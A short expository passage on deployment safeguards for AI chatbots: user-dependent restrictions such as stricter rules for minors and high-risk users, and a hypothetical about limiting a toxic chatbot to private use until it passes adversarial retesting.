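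Restrictions can also depend on the user. OpenAI applies stricter rules on sexual content, graphic violence and several other subjects when it believes a user is under 18, and tests those rules separately. It also trained Astra to be able to refuse more requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk.

A developer could let a toxic chatbot hold private conversations but not post publicly, which would keep most of its abusive outputs away from the people they insult. The release criterion could then set a strict limit for public posting and a looser one for private use. A trial with selected users would not justify lifting the restriction, because people who agree to help test a product are unlikely to attack it as the public would. Before allowing public posts, the developer would need to test the chatbot again with hostile prompts and posting switched on.
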